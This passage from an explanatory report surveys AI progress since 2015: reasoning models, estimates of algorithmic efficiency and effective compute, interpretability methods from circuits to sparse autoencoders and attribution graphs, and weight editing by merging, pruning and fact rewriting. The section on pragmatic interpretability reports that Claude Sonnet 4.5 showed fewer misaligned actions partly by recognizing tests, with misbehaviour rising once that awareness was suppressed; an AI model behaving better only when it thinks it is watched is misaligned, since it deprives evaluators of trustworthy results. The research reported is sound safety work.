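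Human raters are unnecessary when a program can check the answer. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reported on R1-Zero, a model that attempted mathematics and programming problems while a set of rules checked its answers. Training made the steps of successful attempts more likely. Its accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Its answers became much longer during training, although nobody had shown it examples of long reasoning. The researchers did not need to find the weights responsible to discover that longer reasoning helped, because they could follow the scores, lengths and text of the answers.

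Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a gain of roughly 10× on some science and mathematics tests. Its index of general capability has risen by 14 points a year since the first of these models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way.

Some of this improvement comes from using more computation for each answer. When DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer each competition problem 64 times and took the most common answer, accuracy rose from 71 to 86.7 per cent with the same weights. A measure that counts only training compute would miss the 64-fold increase in computation per question. But *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of an answer of fixed quality by about 3× a year, and cheaper hardware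 by another 1.3×.

### From yearly gains to effective compute

Effective compute is the amount of compute an old recipe would need to match a new model, so it grows with both training compute and the efficiency of the recipe. If training compute grows 5× each year and the recipe becomes 3× more efficient, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15× in one year and 15 × 15 = 225× in two. Each further reduction in loss requires a larger multiple of compute, so a model with 15 times the effective compute is not 15 times as capable. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) does the same calculation with lower figures for compute growth, 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, and rounds the result down to 10.

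Two analyses from December 2025 suggest that 3× is too low for recent recipes. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, on which the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. To find how much of this gain came from compute, they looked at families of Llama models, each containing several sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. Within a family, capability rose on average by 0.168 units for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute.

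Compute growing 5× a year therefore adds about 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 units a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that better recipes add 0.297 units a year. Compute would have to grow by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 to produce the same improvement, so their central estimate of algorithmic progress is 6× a year.

This estimate includes everything that the growth of compute doesn't explain, such as better data and any tuning to the benchmarks. It also depends heavily on the slope taken from the Llama models. The Llama 2 family gives 4× a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20×. The full range is 1× to 50×, where 1× would mean no algorithmic progress.

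The other analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, comes from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI. It measures how quickly the training compute needed to match a given score falls after the first model reaches it. The estimated rate is 16× or about 60× a year, depending on the averaging method. Estimates for single capability levels range from 2× to about 30,000×, and the author's best guess is 20×, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 200×. Catching up can also be easier than leading, since later developers can train on the outputs of the leading models. The table, which combines each estimate with 5× growth in compute, therefore leaves this one out.

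| Estimate | Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3× | about 15× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× (1× to 50×) | 30× (5× to 250×) |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× (2× to 50×) | 50× (10× to 250×) |

Multiplying the two factors also suggests that they are independent, but Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. In their analysis, they could account for a 3,360× efficiency gain over an LSTM by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from two changes, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, both of which save more as compute grows. If the researchers are right, much of the apparently steady progress came from using these two changes at larger scales rather than from new discoveries, and efficiency would have improved more slowly if compute had not grown. However, their experiments were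 small, and the result relies on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of compute.

### What the designers of recipes understood

Developers improved networks with a good deal of knowledge about training, some of it about what happens inside a network.

One example is the size of signals. If every layer multiplies the size of its input by 0.9, a signal shrinks to about 0.5% of its original size after 50 layers. If every layer multiplies it by 1.1, the signal grows 117-fold. Either way, training becomes slow or unstable. Designers therefore choose the spread of the random starting weights to keep the factor close to 1, and add normalization steps that rescale the signals during training.

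Gradient noise is another. Each training step estimates the slopes from a batch of examples. If the true slope for some weight is 1 and the slopes from single examples have a standard deviation of 10, averaging 100 examples reduces the error of the estimate to 10/√100 = 1, as large as the slope itself. With 10,000 examples, the error is 0.1. Well below 100 examples, larger batches improve each step a great deal, but far above 100 they add computation and little accuracy. In 2018, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI used a similar ratio of noise to slope to predict the largest useful batch for tasks from image recognition to video games.

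This knowledge guides decisions, but it doesn't reveal what a trained network has learned. The rule for starting weights applies before the network has seen any data, and it is the same whether the network will label photographs or translate French. The noise calculation uses the spread of the slopes and doesn't depend on what the weights do. Someone could know both thoroughly and still be unable to say which weights in GPT-3 store the capital of France, or which ones to change to make it better at arithmetic. A developer with a complete account of GPT-3's weights would also not know, from that alone, how much data to buy for the next model.

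Even knowledge of training has often been too weak to replace experiments. Developers followed Kaplan's rule in large, expensive runs for about two years before anyone corrected it. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Developers find out which innovations fail at large scale by training larger models and comparing the scores.

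The residual connection, the transformer, the Chinchilla rule and reinforcement learning on checkable problems are among the most important advances of the period, and none of them came from inspecting trained networks. Their inventors worked with scores, training curves and ideas about how training behaves, all of which an AI system can also use when it helps to design a successor. A few published recipe changes did come from inspecting trained networks, and the leading laboratories, which no longer describe their recipes in full, may have learned more from trained weights than they report.

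## 2015 to 2026: how far interpretability lags behind model size

While developers improved networks by changing the training recipe, interpretability researchers tried to find out what the trained networks had learned. In 2015, engineers at Google used an early method that kept an image network's weights fixed and adjusted the pixels of a picture until a chosen part of the network responded strongly. The result gave a rough idea of what that part detected. The field later grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to the introduction to Robert Wiblin's interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Researchers now use its methods on leading commercial models, but the methods explain only part of what those models do.

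### From image networks to GPT-2

Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2020 that the connections between a network's neurons can contain readable algorithms. A neuron is a unit that adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total. In InceptionV1, a Google image network with roughly 7 million weights, they found a neuron that responded to cars. Its incoming weights were positive for window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and for wheel detectors in the lower part. Researchers call a group of connected parts like this a circuit. A year later the team understood one small part of the network, its curve detectors, well enough to write working weights for a set of them by hand, without any training.

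The next layer, however, spread the car signal over several neurons that mostly responded to dogs. Neurons that respond to more than one concept are common, probably because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, which is known as superposition (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*). Naming the neurons one by one therefore won't explain a network.

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied attention heads in a language model instead of neurons in an image model. Each head determines which earlier positions in the text to draw on and what to copy from them. Their model, GPT-2 small, has 124 million weights and 144 heads. The task was to finish sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. GPT-2 small gets about 80 per cent of these right, according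 to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a test bed.

To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues replaced one head's output with its output on a different sentence and measured how much the preference for Mary changed. They traced the behaviour to 26 heads. Some of these detect that John occurs twice. Others carry that information to the end of the sentence and make later heads attend less to John, and a last group copies the remaining name. With all the other heads held at their average output, these 26 kept 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name.

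But when they disabled the heads that copy the name, other heads took over part of the job, so removing a part does not always show what it normally does. A post by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, adds that the circuit is very complex for such a simple behaviour and leaves out the MLPs. These are the blocks of neurons between the attention layers, and they hold about twice as many weights as those layers.

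### Splitting a model's activity into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition. It describes the model's activity in terms of a very large number of candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), all at OpenAI, describe a version in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that works as follows:

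1. The model reads a large amount of text, and the researchers record its activity at one layer. This is a long list of numbers for each word piece.
2. An encoder multiplies the list by a matrix, which gives a score to each candidate feature, or "latent".
3. The autoencoder keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
4. Each latent has a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the original one. A decoder multiplies each remaining score by its direction and adds up the results. The total is the reconstruction.
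5. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the squared difference between the reconstruction and the original.
6. After training, people or language models read the passages that activate a latent and try to say what it represents.

For example, suppose the activity consists of two numbers that mean little on their own, and the autoencoder has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the activity is (3, 4.2) and the encoder uses the same directions, the scores are 3, 4.2 and 5.16. With k = 1, the autoencoder keeps only the third latent, and the reconstruction is 5.16 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.096, 4.128). The squared error is 0.0144, so this one latent accounts for nearly all of both numbers.

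*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. One of the autoencoders had 34 million latents, but Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million were "alive", meaning that they activated at least once in 10 million word pieces. A month later, Gao and colleagues described a 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4, trained on 40 billion word pieces, in which only 7 per cent of latents were dead.

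### What the features leave out

Gao and colleagues tested how much the imperfect reconstruction matters by replacing GPT-4's original activity at one layer with the reconstruction from the 16 million latents. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

A tenfold difference in training compute equals about 17 months of growth at the recent rate of about 5× a year, so the loss of ability is smaller than it may sound. However, the replacement affected only one layer, and a latent can improve the reconstruction without having a clear meaning. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that many of the activations they sampled, especially in GPT-4, do not yet fit a single concept.

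The same GPT-4 autoencoder looks almost perfect on an older measure, where it scored 98.2 per cent. A score of 100 per cent means that the model predicts as well with the reconstruction as with the original activity, and 0 per cent means that it does as badly as when all activity at that layer is set to zero. Setting the activity to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. For example, if the loss is normally 2.0 and rises to 10.0 with the activity at zero, a score of 98.2 per cent corresponds to a loss of 2.144. That increase of 0.144 is more than twice the predicted gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla.

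Explanations of individual latents can be misleading too. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" can score well because it covers every case in which the latent is active, but it also covers many cases in which the latent is inactive.

Accurate reconstruction is also weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data with known features. Three found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the data.

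Sparse autoencoders also did poorly in practical tests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried using them to detect harmful intent in requests that differed from the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are weighted sums trained to detect one chosen concept, and the team cut back its basic research on autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple alternatives matched several of the autoencoders' apparent successes. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that autoencoders are better suited to discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for. This seems fair, since a probe can find only the concept it was trained to detect. But an editor who wants to strengthen a known skill needs to find known concepts, and autoencoders have been worse at that.

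### Tracing the steps between features

Features at a single layer do not show how a model gets from a question to an answer, so Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders, networks that learn to predict the outputs of a model's MLPs. Each feature reads the model's activity at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones, so the features can stand in for the MLPs. The largest transcoder, trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features.

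For a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next word piece as the original on 50 per cent of the test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. To study one prompt, the team added corrections for the remaining errors and held the attention patterns fixed, which made the replacement's output match the original's exactly. Under these conditions, one feature's contribution to another is the first feature's activity times the strength of the connection between them.

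The resulting map of contributions is called an attribution graph. It can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the team prunes it. The default settings remove about nine tenths of the features and other nodes, and reduce by 20 per cent the share of the behaviour that the graph explains. The pruned graph may still have tens of thousands of connections, which a researcher has to group and interpret.

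Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas become active first and then contribute to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step.

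The graphs treat attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between words but not why. The team got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Understanding each circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, whereas a model's written reasoning can run to thousands.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining one path that estimates the answer with another that works out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes carrying the one. The model can evidently perform a computation without being able to report it correctly, and an editor who relied on its explanation would look for the wrong mechanism.

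### Partial understanding as the goal

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team had been disappointed by progress, including its own, and most existing methods struggled with large models carrying out long tasks. It decided to work on specific safety problems and try the simplest methods first. The team wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach", but it did not rule out achieving this with more time and investment.

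The team's main example was a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, partly because the model had become better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Nanda (2025) points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple technique worked better than more complex ones. The technique required finding one useful direction and left nearly everything else about the model unexplained.

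*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal. OpenAI's team had trained new language models with very few connections. Half a dozen neurons and attention channels were enough to explain behaviours about as complex as the one in GPT-2, where the circuit had 26 heads with 64 channels each. The new circuits were often simple enough to understand fully in a day. But these models were built to be readable, and it isn't yet clear how well the method would explain an ordinary model. A commenter also objected that a person cannot keep in mind all the detail in a large model, and cannot be sure of an answer about one part without ruling out hidden structure elsewhere.

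AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* similarly argues that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for people to grasp. This would limit human researchers more than AI systems, which could work through a much longer explanation.

### Reading the words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates how a small change in the activity at a layer would affect each word piece the model might produce, then or later. Averaging these effects over 1,000 prompts gives one direction for each word piece in the vocabulary. The word pieces whose directions best match the current activity form a short list of what the model is ready to produce, even if it never does.

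For instance, the researchers asked Claude models to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. At one point in the copied sentence, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine" at later layers and "seven" later still. In another experiment, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and it settled on soccer. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby one, it answered "Rugby".

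Activity that a few of these directions can describe made up at most 10 per cent of the variation at any layer, but it had a large effect on what the model reported. The team split representations of concepts into this readable part and the remainder, then tried swapping one concept for another in each. Swapping the readable part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder. The model could still write fluently with the readable part suppressed, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The method is therefore a useful guide to some deliberate steps, but it leaves most of the automatic processing unread. It also works poorly in roughly the first third of the layers and, in its basic form, finds only concepts that a single word piece can express.

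### Handing the work to AI systems

Researchers can already locate circuits automatically, but people still do most of the explaining. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave that job to language models. Their agent looks at how one component behaves, proposes an explanation of what it does, writes code to test the explanation by intervening on the component, and revises the explanation if the test contradicts it.

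They tested it on 84 small circuits for tasks such as counting and sorting. The circuits came from programs with known steps, so the right explanations were known. They ran the agent with each of four language models. The best scores were 79 per cent for choosing a component's general role from five categories and 83 per cent for identifying the overall task. Descriptions of what each component did were weaker, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1. Most failures came from incomplete tests or faulty code, and strong models usually began with a sensible hypothesis. On a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary model with 8 billion weights, the best agent explained 8 of 10 components correctly.

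These results are encouraging, but the artificial circuits averaged only two components, and other researchers had already located the Llama circuit. An agent may also remember a published explanation instead of working it out. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 described the main parts of the GPT-2 circuit when asked about it. Khan and colleagues left that circuit out of their benchmark for this reason.

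*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a different approach, in which one network learns to use another's activity to predict its behaviour. The first part of the system compresses the activity into a few concepts, and the second part answers questions using only those concepts. More data and compute could improve the system without more human effort. But it is trained to predict accurately, and accurate predictions do not guarantee that its concepts match the causes of the behaviour.

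### Measuring the lag

Interpretability has almost caught up in the size of the networks it studies. The 2022 circuit was in a model more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, which was already two years old. In 2024, researchers applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet within three months of its release. But network size only measures whether a method can be run, which depends largely on access and computing power.

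By contrast, the largest network that anyone fully understands is tiny. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of small networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. According to a summary of *AlgZoo*, the largest one the team more or less fully understands has 32 weights. GPT-3 has over five billion times as many. ARC's standard for full understanding is unusually strict, though, and people can use and even edit a network with far less understanding of it.

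The share of a model's behaviour explained is more informative, but the published figures measure different things.

| Study | Network | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | GPT-2 small | 87% | Preference for the right name in one kind of sentence, using only the circuit's heads |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | 10% | Training compute that gives equal performance, with one layer reconstructed |
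| Ameisen and colleagues, 2025 | 18-layer model | 50% | Next word pieces matched, with all MLPs replaced |
| Gurnee and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At most 10% | Variation in activity that the readable directions describe |

The figures therefore don't form a trend. The compute equivalent is the most useful one for comparing interpretability with progress in AI, because it uses the same unit as the estimates of better recipes. If researchers repeated the measurement on each new generation of models, a rising percentage would show that interpretability was catching up. But Gao and colleagues found that larger models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error, which is a reason to expect the percentage to fall if methods stay the same.

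A stricter test would be to run the model using only activity predicted from the written explanations. Gao and colleagues tried this at one layer of GPT-2 small, and found that simple explanations based on short word patterns could account for more of the model than pairs of adjacent words do. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests its author can think of.

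Research hours per circuit have improved more clearly in one respect, because agents can now do some of the work that took people hours. However, the hours are not directly comparable, because an attribution graph covers one prompt, while the GPT-2 circuit covers a whole family of sentences. No one knows how many circuits a large model contains. Faster explanations would greatly help an editor who needs only the circuit behind one fault, but would be much less help to someone who wants to redesign the whole network.

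### When looking inside changed the recipe

Induction heads are the best-known case of a discovery inside trained networks that influenced a new architecture. Anthropic researchers described them in 2021. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, an induction head helps predict "Potter". A head in an earlier layer first marks each word with the word before it, so "Potter" is marked with "Harry". At the second "Harry", the induction head finds the word with that mark and copies it.

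In 2022 Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used this behaviour to improve state-space models, which carry a running memory through a text instead of comparing every pair of positions. They trained small models on an artificial task that requires an induction head. A transformer answered every question correctly, while S4D, an earlier state-space model, answered about 36 per cent correctly. The team then designed H3, which can store recent words and multiply signals from different positions to compare them, and it also answered every question. On ordinary text, H3's perplexity, roughly the number of word pieces a model is choosing among, was within 0.4 of a transformer's. A version with two attention layers beat the transformer by 1.0.

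Trial and error would probably have led to something like H3, though perhaps later. Researchers had used artificial memory tasks since at least 2014, and H3's designers used one too. The discovery of induction heads gave them reason to think a particular small test would predict performance on real text, which reduced the work of searching. They didn't need to know which weights implemented the behaviour in any large model.

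Researchers found attention sinks by looking at attention patterns. The shares of attention that a head gives to different positions must add up to 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant, and many heads put most of the excess on the first word piece. In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues found that this explained why models failed on long texts when a program kept only the most recent word pieces to save memory. Discarding the first word pieces raised the perplexity of a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model above 5,000, and keeping the first four along with the recent ones brought it down to 5.4. Replacing those four with line breaks worked almost as well, so their position mattered more than their content.

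Someone could have found this fix by trying different rules for what to keep, and each trial would not have needed much compute. But without the attention patterns, they would have had little reason to suspect that four irrelevant word pieces were so important.

Gated attention is a weaker example, because its designers found it mainly by search. In 2025 researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team compared about 30 variants of models with up to 15 billion weights. The best change multiplied each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, calculated from the current word piece, so that a head's output could be reduced when it wasn't useful. This improved performance and made training more stable. The team also found that the average share of attention on the first word piece fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent. That measurement helped explain the improvement, but the team could have chosen the change from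 benchmark scores alone.

More recently, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. If a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, training it to say something in one situation could change how it reasons in another. The model's behaviour did improve on uninterrupted tasks, although the training had not directly rewarded that behaviour. Suppressing the new representations removed most of the gain.

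Developers often vary training data, so one might have tried such examples anyway. But this is the case where developers seem least likely to have found the method soon by trial and error, because scores alone would have given them little reason to expect the training to carry over. The gain was in ethical conduct, however, and it is not yet clear whether the same approach can make a successor more capable.

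## 2015 to 2026: merging, pruning and editing trained weights

Since 2015, researchers have changed trained weights directly without being able to explain a whole network. They have deleted weights, averaged several networks into one, added and subtracted the effects of fine-tuning, and rewritten individual facts stored in a network. Some of these edits improve a network, and most require very little knowledge of what its weights do.

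### Averaging models that share a starting point

Developers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the version with the best score and discard the rest. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged the versions instead. If θ₁ to θₖ are the complete lists of weights of k fine-tuned models, the "soup" is

θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ) / k

In a soup of two models, a weight that is 0.4 in one and 0.6 in the other becomes their average, 0.5. The soup is a single network, so running it takes no more compute than running one of the original models.

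Including a few poor models can make an average less accurate, so the main model-soup method selects which fine-tuned versions to average. It starts with the version that does best on a validation set and adds another only if the average then scores at least as well. For ViT-G, a large image network, this kept 14 of 58 versions. Their average labelled 90.94 per cent of ImageNet's test images correctly, compared with 90.72 per cent for the version that did best in validation. For the smaller CLIP model, the selective average scored 81.03 per cent and the best single version 80.38. Averaging all 72 CLIP versions gave only 79.97 per cent, though this average did better than the best single version on sketches and other unusual images.

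Averaging two networks' weights can fail even when both networks work well. In the earlier network with two weights, 1 and 5 fit the training example perfectly, and so do 5 and 1. But their average, 3 and 3, has a product of 9 instead of 5, so the network turns an input of 2 into 18 instead of 10. Averaging is safer when the solutions are close together. For example, averaging 2 and 2.5 with 2.2 and 2.27 gives weights with a product of about 5.01.

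Two networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂ have linear mode connectivity if the error stays low along the whole straight line between them, (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂ for every α from 0 to 1. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) credits the term to Jonathan Frankle and colleagues. According to Wortsman and colleagues, Frankle's team trained pairs of networks on ImageNet from the same random starting weights, but with the examples in a different order. Averaging the weights of such a pair gave a network that did no better than guessing. If the two networks shared the first part of their training before separating, averaging did not reduce accuracy.

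On hard tasks, networks need to share some training, not just a random start, to end up in the same region of low error, or basin. Models fine-tuned from one pre-trained model usually share a basin, although a high learning rate can move one of them out of it.

Averaging the weights of separately trained networks works badly, partly because their hidden units can be in a different order. Two units can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. Both networks may have a wheel detector, one at position 12 and the other at position 700, and averaging blends each detector with something unrelated. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) reordered one network's units to match the other's before averaging, and found a low-error path between two independently trained image networks. They also found a counterexample, so unit order doesn't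 explain every failure.

The method is harder to apply to more than two networks. It aligns each one with the average of the others, and *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may not lie in any basin. The paper proposes merging the networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, though this takes more computation.

### Adding and subtracting the effects of fine-tuning

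A shared starting point also makes it possible to treat fine-tuning as a change that can be added or removed. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined a task vector as

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_pre-trained

and edited models with θ_new = θ_pre-trained + λτ, where λ sets the strength of the edit. If fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.56, its entry in the task vector is 0.06. Adding the vector with λ = 1 recreates the fine-tuned model, and subtracting it lowers the weight to 0.44.

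Researchers made GPT-2 Large less toxic without needing to know which weights produce toxic text. They fine-tuned the model on toxic comments until 57 per cent of its outputs were toxic, then subtracted the resulting change in weights, called a task vector, from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left the share at 4.8 per cent, which is good evidence that the direction of the change mattered.

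Adding task vectors combines skills but loses some accuracy. With two image tasks, the combined model kept on average 98.9 per cent of the accuracy of the separate specialists, and with all eight it kept 91.2 per cent. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) still treated matching the specialists as the ideal for this kind of merging.

Task vectors can also transfer a skill by analogy. Ilharco and colleagues adapted a model to judge whether Yelp reviews were positive without using labelled Yelp reviews. They took the task vector from training on labelled Amazon reviews, added one from training on unlabelled Yelp text and subtracted one from training on unlabelled Amazon text. For a medium-sized model, accuracy on Yelp rose from 92.3 per cent with labelled Amazon reviews alone to 93.0 per cent, close to the 93.4 per cent from training on labelled Yelp reviews.

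### Searching for the best merge

With these methods, someone must decide which models to combine and in what proportions. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) at the Tokyo company Sakana AI used an evolutionary algorithm to choose the proportions. They wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese, so they chose one Japanese model and two English mathematics models, all fine-tuned from the same 7-billion-weight model.

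The merging method first sets a fraction p of each task vector's entries, chosen at random, to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). If p is 0.9, it keeps a tenth of the changes and makes them ten times as large. For each weight, it then finds whether the models' changes are positive or negative overall, and averages only the changes with that sign.

The algorithm chose only six numbers, two for each source model, which set how much of the model's task vector to keep and how much weight to give it. It tried 1,000 combinations, scored each on 1,069 translated problems, and moved its search towards those that scored well. The final test used 250 different problems.

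| Model | Correct answers in Japanese |
|---|---|
| Japanese model | 9.6% |
| First mathematics model, WizardMath | 18.4% |
| Second mathematics model, Abel | 30.0% |
| Same merging method with standard settings | 35.2% |
| Best source model after fine-tuning on the 1,069 problems | 43.2% |
| Evolved merge | 52.0% |
| Evolved merge with extra layers from the Japanese model | 55.2% |

For the last row, the algorithm left the weights in each layer unchanged and searched for a better sequence of layers. When the team tried this with larger models, the search skipped one layer of an English-language mathematics model. Removing that layer alone raised the model's score from 8 to 10 per cent, although the search used no explanation of what the layer did.

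The evolved models solved problems that all the source models got wrong, which Akiba and colleagues describe as evidence of emergent capabilities. But an answer counted as correct only if the reasoning was in Japanese, and the problems were translated from an English benchmark on which WizardMath by itself scored 83.2 per cent. The team examined problems that a merge of the larger models solved but its mathematics source model did not. In some, the source model had reasoned correctly but in English, and in others it had misunderstood the Japanese or reasoned incorrectly.

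The merge therefore produced a useful combination of abilities that none of the source models had, but probably not mathematical ability beyond theirs. A stronger test would look for problems that the merged model can solve but none of the source models can in any language.

Search has remained central to merging. The 2026 survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* describes finding a good merge as an optimization problem over settings and layer arrangements. It reports that Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier scores to predict which settings to try next, can match evolutionary search with far fewer trials, especially when only the mixing proportions vary.

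### Removing weights

Pruning usually aims to make a network smaller without making it worse. The simplest version, magnitude pruning, sets a weight to zero if its absolute value is below a threshold. The procedure in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015) then retrains the remaining weights, because accuracy drops sharply without retraining. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that repeating this procedure reduced the number of weights in AlexNet by a factor of 9.

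A weight's size is a crude guide to its importance. A weight of 0.1 that usually receives an input of 100 contributes 10, while a weight of 2 that usually receives 0.5 contributes only 1. For each weight matrix W, *SparseGPT* (2023) uses a sample of the inputs X to look for a matrix Ŵ with many zeros that keeps ‖WX − ŴX‖² small, so the layer's outputs change as little as possible. It also adjusts the remaining weights. If two inputs are nearly always equal and have weights of 0.3 and 0.5, it can delete the first weight and raise the second to 0.8.

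SparseGPT removed up to 60 per cent of the weights from models with about 175 billion weights, in under 4.5 hours and without retraining, with little loss of accuracy. A pruned model can need less compute to run, so an AI laboratory could run more copies, but the method is not designed to make any copy more capable.

Yet removing part of a network can sometimes improve its answers. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, introduced a method called LASER. It uses the fact that any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces:

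W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has a size σ, and LASER keeps the k largest pieces and drops the rest. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.2) has pieces of size 3 and 0.2, and dropping the smaller one leaves the rows (3, 0) and (0, 0).

The researchers tried this on different matrices and layers, dropping different shares of the pieces. They kept the edit that scored best on a fifth of the questions and reported results on the rest. Editing one matrix of GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, raised its accuracy on a test of facts from 13.1 to 24.0 per cent. Llama 2's accuracy on a reasoning test rose from 44.8 to 63.4 per cent. But GPT-J did slightly worse on one of the other tests, and its perplexity on its own training text rose from 4.8 to as much as 5.0.

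The held-out questions make it unlikely that these gains were just luck in the search, but they don't explain the gains. Sharma and colleagues found that the facts GPT-J recovered were mostly rare in its training data. They suggest that the small pieces often push towards wrong answers of the right type, and that the conflict leads the model to say a common word such as "the". They formed this hypothesis by studying edits the search had already found, and left open why training would put conflicting answers there.

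### Writing a fact into a chosen layer

Methods for editing facts rely the most on interpretability. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues first looked for where a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. In the first run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the second, random noise obscures the words "The Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong. The third repeats the second but restores the activity from the first run at one place in the network. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that place probably carries information about the fact. On average, restoring the output of middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject's name had a strong effect.

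The team then treated an MLP's output matrix W as a store of facts. A key k is a list of numbers that represents the subject, and Wk is the value that the matrix retrieves for it. Their editing method, ROME, replaces the value for a key k* with a new value v*:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

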